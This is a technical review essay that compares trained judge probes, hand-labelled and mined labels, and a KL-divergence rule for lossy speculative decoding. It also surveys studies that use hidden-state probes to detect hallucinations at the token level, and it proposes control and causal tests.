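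Garipov and colleagues trained the hand-labelled probe with the same hyperparameters as for mined labels, which could mean the same value of the penalty setting $C$ or the same search for one. With a fixed $C$, the penalty constrains the probe more when errors are rare, because the weight of the data relative to the penalty is roughly proportional to $n\pi(1-\pi)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share that are errors. If 5% of hand-labelled tokens were errors, compared with 20% of mined ones, the penalty would be about 3.4 times as strong relative to the data for the same number of tokens. At 1%, it would be about 16 times as strong. This is probably a minor issue, because the AUROC on mined labels hardly depended on $C$.

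Bachmann and colleagues limited overfitting quite differently. With their learning rate and batch size, weight decay shrinks the weights by only about 2% over ten passes through 30,000 tokens, so they must have relied mainly on early stopping. Neither approach is obviously better for a few hundred errors, and it would have been easy to try both.

The original comparison with top-K was more favourable to the judge than the one in the replication. Bachmann and colleagues compare accuracies, but their table of accepted tokens leaves out the top-K rule, and a judge that accepted fewer tokens than top-K would tend to be more accurate. They also discuss K = 5, which is fairly permissive; K = 2 would have been a stronger baseline. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since the judge accepted 19 or 20 tokens from drafts of 25, but a plot like the one in the replication might have shown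 a smaller advantage.

Garipov and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They put much more work into the mined labels and had little reason to keep improving a hand-labelled probe once it had failed. This could happen without bad faith, and they describe the procedure openly enough for others to criticise it. The original result has the opposite conflict of interest, because the people who tested the judge had also invented it.

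### Comparing the hand labels with mined labels

Both groups trained on ARC and Alpaca and tested on GSM8K, so this difference between training and test data doesn't explain the conflict. But it matters for the claim by Garipov and colleagues that mining produces better training data than people do, because their mined labels came from GSM8K's own training problems, while fewer than half of the questions for hand labelling were about mathematics.

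In their own transfer test, the probe trained on mined GSM8K labels also did worse than top-K on harder maths. Since a change in difficulty alone can have this effect, the hand-labelled probe's worse performance after a change of subject is weak evidence against hand labels. The mined set was also far larger. A fair comparison would use the same number of labels from the same problems.

In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, the mixture of maths and code also changed how many tokens a probe accepted at a given threshold. This shouldn't explain the failed replication, because the replication plotted accuracy against accepted tokens.

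For a team with small models and about ten hours available, the experiment shows that labelling a few hundred mixed responses by hand and reusing the AutoJudge training settings is a poor way to speed up grade-school maths. Such a team would do better to mine labels or use top-K. The experiment doesn't refute the original claim, which remains plausible but unconfirmed because no one outside the original group has trained a hand-labelled judge for a 70B or 405B target. It also doesn't show which of the suggested explanations is right.

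### A fair replication

Two experiments could remove some of the uncertainty without new labels. If Garipov and colleagues still have their 501 labelled responses, they could run the text through the 70B model, which would take very little computing time, then train a new probe on its hidden states and test it with the 8B draft model. If this probe beat top-K, the small models would be the likely cause of the failure. They could also train probes on random samples of 150, 500 and 1,500 mined critical tokens, each with a proportionate number of harmless ones, to see how many labels a probe needs on GSM8K.

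Testing whether people label worse than the search does requires both to label the same tokens. Researchers could mine 300 GSM8K problems, which would give about 5,100 mismatches and 1,000 critical tokens. Two annotators would then judge each draft token without seeing the mined label or each other's answers. At two minutes per problem, they would need about 20 hours in total. The researchers would train one probe on the mined labels and another on the hand labels, using the same hidden states, so only the labels would differ.

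The annotators would need written instructions that settle the doubtful cases in advance:

- whether a false statement counts if the solution later corrects it;
- whether it counts if the final answer doesn't depend on it;
- where a mistaken stretch of text ends;
- what to do with a token that is true but leads towards a method that won't work.

The researchers should report kappa for the labels the annotators gave before discussing their disagreements, and compare it with the agreement between two mining runs. In the earlier example, based on the instability that Sun and colleagues measured, two runs would agree on 84% of mismatches, with a kappa of only about 0.5. If that example is roughly right, annotators wouldn't need to agree very closely to be as consistent as mining with random sampling.

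Repeating the original experiment is a larger job. It would need about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and two annotators for every answer. At one minute per answer, the marking would take 33 hours, not counting writing questions, correcting answers and settling disagreements. The 70B model would be a sensible choice, because Bachmann and colleagues reported good results with it and ran it on two graphics cards, while the 405B model needed eight.

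The researchers should use all the GSM8K test problems and plot each probe against top-K, starting at K = 2. They should choose the penalty and the weight on errors separately for each kind of label, using questions kept out of both training and testing. They should train each probe on several random subsets of the questions, because with so few errors a handful of examples could change the result. Ideally both groups would agree on the procedure beforehand and a third group would run it. The researchers should publish the questions, the answers, the instructions, the code and each annotator's original labels.

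If Bachmann and colleagues released TokenCourt, anyone could train a judge on it for the 8B target in an hour or two and test it with the 1B draft model. If that judge also lost to top-K, the small models would probably explain the failed replication. If it beat top-K, the cause would more likely be the later labels or the way Garipov and colleagues trained on them.

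## What information the probe reads

Bachmann and colleagues chose to read hidden states because they saw Llama-3.1-405B correct false statements they had forced it to make, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When it was too late to fix an answer, the model often commented on the completion instead.

The examples show only that some hidden state contains information about the mistake by the time a correction begins. The correction may begin several tokens after the error, but a probe has to detect the error at "Berlin". The difference may also reflect the token's low probability rather than its falsehood. Llama gives "Berlin" a tiny probability there, but it does the same for many correct tokens. A probe that detected only improbable tokens would add little to the standard rule, which already rejects them.

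The trained judge seems to detect more than surprise. It accepted much longer stretches of GPT-4o's answers and of Wikipedia summaries than the standard rule did, including one whole correct answer that the standard rule rejected after two words. It also accepted the opening of an answer to a puzzle about roommates, then rejected the answer where it went wrong. Using the judge preserved the target model's accuracy on benchmarks, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply accepting everything.

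The Berlin example does not explain AutoJudge's results well, however. When the target model corrects a wrong number, a person still marks the number as an error, while the mining search by Garipov and colleagues labels it harmless. A sign that the model is about to correct itself should therefore make a probe trained on hand labels more likely to predict "error" and one trained on mined labels more likely to predict "harmless". AutoJudge's results must come from some other information.

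### Disagreement between the two models

Sun and colleagues propose that a trained judge mostly measures how far the two models' predictions differ. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_d) = \sum_v P_t(v) \log \frac{P_t(v)}{P_d(v)}$$

Here $P_t(v)$ and $P_d(v)$ are the probabilities that the target and draft models give to token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the draft model gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under the target model.

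This table gives invented probabilities for three positions in the pencil problem:

| Next token | Target model | Draft model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the product | 36: 80%, 38: 20% | 36: 30%, 38: 70% | 0.53 |
| the connecting word | "so": 55%, "thus": 45% | "so": 45%, "thus": 55% | 0.02 |
| the opening | "Tom": 70%, "3": 20%, "Let": 10% | "Tom": 10%, "3": 80%, "Let": 10% | 1.08 |

For the product, the sum is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53.

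Sun and colleagues turn this into a rule that needs no training. It accepts a mismatched draft token if the divergence at that position is below a threshold, but rejects every mismatch where the target model gives its own most likely token a probability above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule correctly accepts "thus" and rejects "38". But it also rejects "3" as the opening, a harmless token of the kind judge decoding is meant to accept. The divergence is large whenever the models strongly prefer different tokens, even if the choice affects only the wording.

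To compare the divergence with AutoJudge, Sun and colleagues sorted GSM8K tokens into ten groups by the trained probe's score. The average divergence rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The entropy of each model's prediction, which measures how unsure the model is, showed no such trend. The probe's score therefore has little to do with the draft model's confidence. Acceptance rules based on entropy also lost accuracy much faster than the KL rule.

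The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because group averages can rise smoothly even when two measures disagree about many individual tokens. A more informative test would be to calculate the AUROC of the divergence alone on AutoJudge's mined labels and compare it with the trained probe's 0.82.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sun and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the probe and the divergence depend on the same quantities. It has four steps:

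1. Let $\delta_i$ be the target model's score for token $i$ minus the draft model's score, before either model converts its scores into probabilities. The quantity $\Delta_{ij}$ from the discussion of features is then $\delta_i - \delta_j$.
2. If these differences are small, the divergence is approximately
$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_i \sum_j P_d(i)\, P_d(j)\, \Delta_{ij}^2.$$
3. Each model computes its scores as a linear function of its last hidden state, so every $\Delta_{ij}$ is a linear function of the two models' states, plus a constant.
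4. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden states have entries. There are therefore enough pairs of tokens to write any linear probe's score as a weighted sum of the $\Delta_{ij}$, plus a constant.

The researchers conclude that the probe draws a linear boundary and the divergence draws a quadratic one, both in terms of the same differences, so the divergence can replace the probe.

The fourth step is true of every linear probe on these states. A probe that detects whether the text is about pencils is also a weighted sum of the $\Delta_{ij}$, and so is a probe trained on random labels. The theorem therefore doesn't show what AutoJudge has learned. Two measures computed from the same $\Delta_{ij}$ also need not be similar. If every $\Delta_{ij}$ changes sign, the approximate divergence stays the same, but the probe's weighted sum changes sign. Similarly, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated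 when $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero.

The assumption of small differences is doubtful for mismatches, which the rule has to decide about, because the models may be far apart there. Sun and colleagues argue that the models are close on accepted text, since large discrepancies lead to rejection. The approximation works well for the product in the table, giving 0.52 when the true divergence is 0.53, but for the opening it gives 0.54, half the true value.

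The KL rule and AutoJudge also use information from different positions. To judge the token 38, the KL rule compares the predictions that the two models made at "=", before either had read 38. AutoJudge reads the states at 38, which produce scores for the next token, such as "pencils" or "wait". The $\Delta_{ij}$ in the probe and in the divergence therefore concern different tokens, although the proof treats them as the same. The choice of position could matter in practice. Garipov and colleagues report that their classifier was substantially more accurate with the state at the token than with the state before it, although their AUROCs for the two differ by only 0.003.

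The proof also wrongly assumes that a training label records whether the two models have the same set of K most likely tokens. AutoJudge's labels record whether the final answer changed. Under the proof's definition, with K = 1 and greedy decoding, all of AutoJudge's training examples would have the same label, because the two models' most likely tokens differ in every example.

The third step requires the state that the model converts directly into scores. Bachmann and colleagues' judge reads the state before the final normalisation, so the relation isn't exactly linear in their case.

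### How well the KL rule works

The rule works better than the theorem behind it. The table gives accepted tokens per cycle in Sun and colleagues' tests, and the approximate accuracy loss where they report one.

| Test | Draft and target | Standard rule | KL rule | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 1B, 8B | 10.6 | 17.4 | 2 points |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B, 70B | 13.4 | 30.6 | 1 point |
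| GSM8K | Qwen3 0.6B, 8B | 6.9 | 19.2 | 2 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 1B, 8B | 8.8 | 18.0 | "minimal" |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 8B, 70B | 11.5 | 17.7 | "minimal" |
| Hardest MATH-500 problems | Llama 1B, 8B | 13.9 | 32.0 | under 1 point |
| Hardest MATH-500 problems | Llama 8B, 70B | 13.2 | 26.7 | 1.5 points |

The KL rule and AutoJudge performed similarly on GSM8K in vLLM. With the 1B and 8B models, the KL rule ran 1.33 times as fast as standard speculative decoding at 79.5% accuracy, and AutoJudge ran 1.23 times as fast at 79.4%. With the 8B and 70B models, the KL rule ran 1.30 times as fast at 91.9%, and AutoJudge ran 1.28 times as fast at 92.1%. A team that only wants to speed up grade-school maths therefore has little reason to mine labels, because the KL rule does as well without training.

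The KL rule could work for reasons unrelated to the probe. A low divergence guarantees that the two models' predictions are similar. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they give to any set of tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. This bound is 22 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1 and 55 at 0.6, so the guarantee is useful only at low thresholds.

On hard maths, the KL rule held up better than the probe trained on GSM8K, which is evidence that the probe does not simply measure divergence. A probe that had only learned to approximate divergence should have held up too. AutoJudge must also have learned something else, part of which was specific to GSM8K.

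An experiment with different labels also suggests that a linear probe on these states does not always end up measuring divergence. Sun and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, mark the errors in 2,000 wrong GSM8K solutions, which cost about $10, and trained a linear probe on these labels by the AutoJudge method. In the cautious range, it did worse than the probe trained on mined labels. If both probes had measured divergence, the source of the labels would hardly have mattered. The Qwen3-Max labels may have been too few or too noisy, but the result is a reason for caution about replacing annotators with a language model.

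The disagreement that matters seems to occur at only a few tokens. When Sun and colleagues averaged the divergence over each line of reasoning and accepted or rejected whole lines, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points with a similar number of tokens accepted. A single wrong number barely changes the average for a long line.

To better measure what hidden states contribute, researchers could train one classifier on everything in the two models' outputs (the divergence, each token's probability and rank, and the token itself), then add the hidden states and see how much the classifier improves.

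### What hidden states add to a model's output

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test on models' own answers, using two computer security tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test.

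Li and colleagues' baseline combined classifiers that used the answer, its length and format, its full text, the question, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. For multiple choice, the baseline included the model's full response as well as the option it chose. They then added a probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model. The table gives AUROCs.

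| Task | Model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling codes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the recall task, a probe with an AUROC above 0.9 improved the baseline by at most 0.004. Li and colleagues also read Qwen's states in a better way, by turning each code into a separate statement that the code exists. This raised the probe's own score from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.004, so most of what the probe detected was already available from the output.

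However, the recall task may understate how useful hidden states are. For Qwen, a classifier given only the code reached 0.983. The same invented codes could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have memorised many of them. The baseline of 0.989 left little room for improvement, and a gain of 0.004 closes almost 40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On multiple choice, Llama's gain of 0.039 closes 17% of its gap.

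The baseline also takes far longer to run than a linear probe, because it requires asking a model the same question repeatedly, while the probe needs only one pass. When Li and colleagues left out the repeated answers and token probabilities, the baseline got worse and the gain from hidden states grew. In judge decoding, by contrast, the target model's pass already provides the probabilities and ranks, so a probe that improves on them by only 0.004 might not be worth training.

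### Finding the wrong word

Each response in that study had a single label. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, tried to find individual hallucinated words, and probes did much worse. Itkin tested them on RAGTruth, a dataset by Niu and colleagues in which models answer from supplied documents and annotators mark passages that the document contradicts or doesn't support.

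Itkin compared hidden states from the model that wrote each answer with 33 features that don't require access to that model. These include whether a word appears in the document, whether a separate model classifies the sentence as supported by the document, and how improbable the word is under a small third model. The recurrent network in the table reads the whole sequence in both directions, while the linear probe scores each word separately.

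| Method | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Recurrent network on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Recurrent network on the 33 features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Recurrent network on both | 0.748 | 0.793 |

The linear probes performed close to chance, and choosing a better layer didn't help. In a smaller test with Llama-2-7B, the best of the model's 32 layers scored 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a recurrent network.

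Adding hidden states to the 33 features made the scores worse. This is a sign of overfitting, because extra information can't hurt a classifier that has learned to ignore whatever is useless. Overfitting is likely when the hidden states have 16,384 entries and only about one word in 18 is hallucinated. The linear probe could have overfitted for the same reason, so Itkin goes too far in concluding that the model doesn't "know" it is hallucinating.

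Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, got better results from Mistral's hidden states on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, using a five-layer network that judged each token separately. With the first token of each hallucinated passage left out, the network found 42% of the hallucinated tokens, which made up only about 5% of all tokens, and 49% of its flags were correct. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.7 or more. Question answering was the easiest part of RAGTruth in Itkin's tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but the states clearly contain more information than one would infer from an AUROC of 0.57.

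The type of error also affects how well a probe performs. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.87 on a much larger model, but the task was to distinguish invented names and dates from real ones. In RAGTruth, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source document doesn't support it. A hidden state that reflects what the model has learned about the world would be little help in detecting such errors.

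### The first wrong token and the ones after it

Some of the difficulty comes from treating all the tokens in a hallucinated passage alike. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how well simple output signals detect each token of such passages in RAGTruth answers by four models. Entropy detected the first token with an AUROC close to 0.8, but no signal did much better than 0.5 on later tokens.

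Suppose an answer wrongly places a factory in Springfield, Illinois. The model could have named many towns where it wrote "Springfield", so its uncertainty is visible there. After "Springfield", "Illinois" is an obvious continuation.

Snel and Oh expected hidden states to strengthen the pattern but didn't test them. In Gupta and Buscaldi's tests on text by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the five-layer network reached an AUROC of 0.900 for the first token of a hallucination and 0.716 for later ones. Hidden states may therefore retain more information about later tokens than entropy does, although the two studies used different texts.

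This could account for much of Itkin's low scores. The average hallucinated passage in RAGTruth is 9.4 words long, so about one hallucinated word in nine is the first in its passage. When several kinds of error are compared with the same correct words, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector that scores 0.8 on first words and 0.52 on the rest would therefore score 0.55 overall, about the same as Itkin's linear probes. Itkin could check this by reporting the probes' scores for first words separately.

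The low scores on later tokens matter much less in judge decoding, which discards those tokens if the probe detects the first. A monitor that highlights whole false passages could use the first token to find where a passage starts, but would need another method to find where it ends.

### Reading another model's text

If a model's hidden states held information about its own mistakes that another model's did not, a probe should detect those mistakes better from the first model's states. Gupta and Buscaldi tested this by running one model on text that another had generated. A probe on Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, detected the start of SmolLM2's hallucinations better than a probe on SmolLM2 did. But Gemma is the more capable model, and its advantage may come from having learned more facts.

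They therefore also tried the reverse, with SmolLM2 reading text generated by the larger Mistral-7B. This table gives the average precision for finding the first token of each hallucination. This score averages precision, the share of flags that are correct, over different levels of recall. Guessing would give 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 0.172 | 0.130 |
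| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with a check on label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, a larger text model, with the check | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller model did better with three of the five classifiers. The test had only 57 first tokens and one training run per classifier, so differences of this size could easily be luck, as the researchers acknowledge. The results give some reason to doubt that the model that wrote the text has a large advantage, but they don't show that a model that only reads it does better.

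If the model that wrote the text has no such advantage, these probes mostly measure how well a token fits the text and common knowledge, which any competent model can estimate. Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes work on other models' text is consistent with this explanation. The finding is also encouraging for judge decoding, in which the target model always processes text written by another model.

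Gupta and Buscaldi also found that the choice of layers mattered little. They selected the ten layers where hallucinated and correct tokens differed most, but the five-layer network had a slightly better average precision with ten random layers (0.380) than with the selected ones (0.330). The information seems to be spread over much of the model.

### Why scores for whole responses are higher

Probes that judge a whole response often have an AUROC near 0.9, and Itkin cites one study with about 0.87. The AUROC for single tokens can be much lower, because a probe that judges a whole response can combine many weak signals. Suppose a token-level score has an AUROC of 0.57, and every token in a wrong response scores slightly higher on average than the tokens in a correct one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, their average over 30 tokens has an AUROC of about 0.83. Real tokens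 aren't independent, so the improvement would be smaller, but it could still be large.

A response-level probe can also do well without reacting to any error. Models fail more often on hard questions, and a probe can detect from the hidden state that a question is hard before the model starts to answer. This helps to decide which responses to check, but not to choose between 36 and 38, because every token in the response answers the same question.

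If a test pools tokens from many responses, a probe can raise its token-level AUROC by giving every token in a bad response a high score, even if it can't tell which tokens are wrong. Researchers could remove this advantage by calculating the AUROC within each response that contains an error and averaging the results. In judge decoding, the test would compare mismatches within one problem at a time, which matches how the probe is used.

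### Control tasks

A probe that scores well on new text can predict the labels, but it may do so by recognising words, since the hidden state at a token contains information about which token it is. On GSM8K, most critical tokens are probably numbers, and the hand-written rule that rejects numbers and operators did almost as well as AutoJudge at cautious settings.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "thus" might always count as critical and "38" always as harmless. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels, which it can learn only by memorising words. If the probe scores 0.82 on the real labels and 0.80 on the random ones, recognising words could explain nearly all of its success. If its score on the random labels is only 0.55, the real labels must correspond to something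 more general in the hidden states.

Each word's label must stay fixed. If researchers drew a new random label for every occurrence, no probe could predict the labels on new text, and the score would be 0.5 however well the probe memorised words.

A useful addition for judge decoding would be a classifier that sees only the draft token and the target model's preferred token, without hidden states. If it scored close to AutoJudge's 0.82, the probe would be using little more than the identities of the two tokens. Li and colleagues' result with catalogue codes shows that a classifier this simple can be very hard to beat.

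### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that passes a control task may read information that doesn't affect the model's output. A probe could surely learn to detect from the state at "38" that the number is even, but that wouldn't show that this information affects the model's next word.

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads to correct errors, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the effect. A judge head's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so researchers could move the state at "38" further toward "error" and check whether "wait" becomes more likely as the next token. This test is simple for a probe on the last layer, because the model uses that layer's state only to choose the next token. If corrections became no more likely, the probe would be reading something that accompanies errors but doesn't cause the model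 to correct them.

Itkin describes two studies of this kind. Roy and colleagues could detect hallucinations with probes but couldn't use the probes to steer the model towards a correct answer. Akarlar copied hidden states between correct and hallucinated responses. Copying a state from a hallucinated response corrupted a correct one in 87.5% of cases, but copying in the other direction repaired the hallucinated response in only 33.3%. Hidden states therefore affect whether a response is correct, but copying a whole state doesn't show whether the part that a probe reads is responsible.

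An engineer who only wants faster generation doesn't need the model to use the information, as long as the probe's predictions are right.
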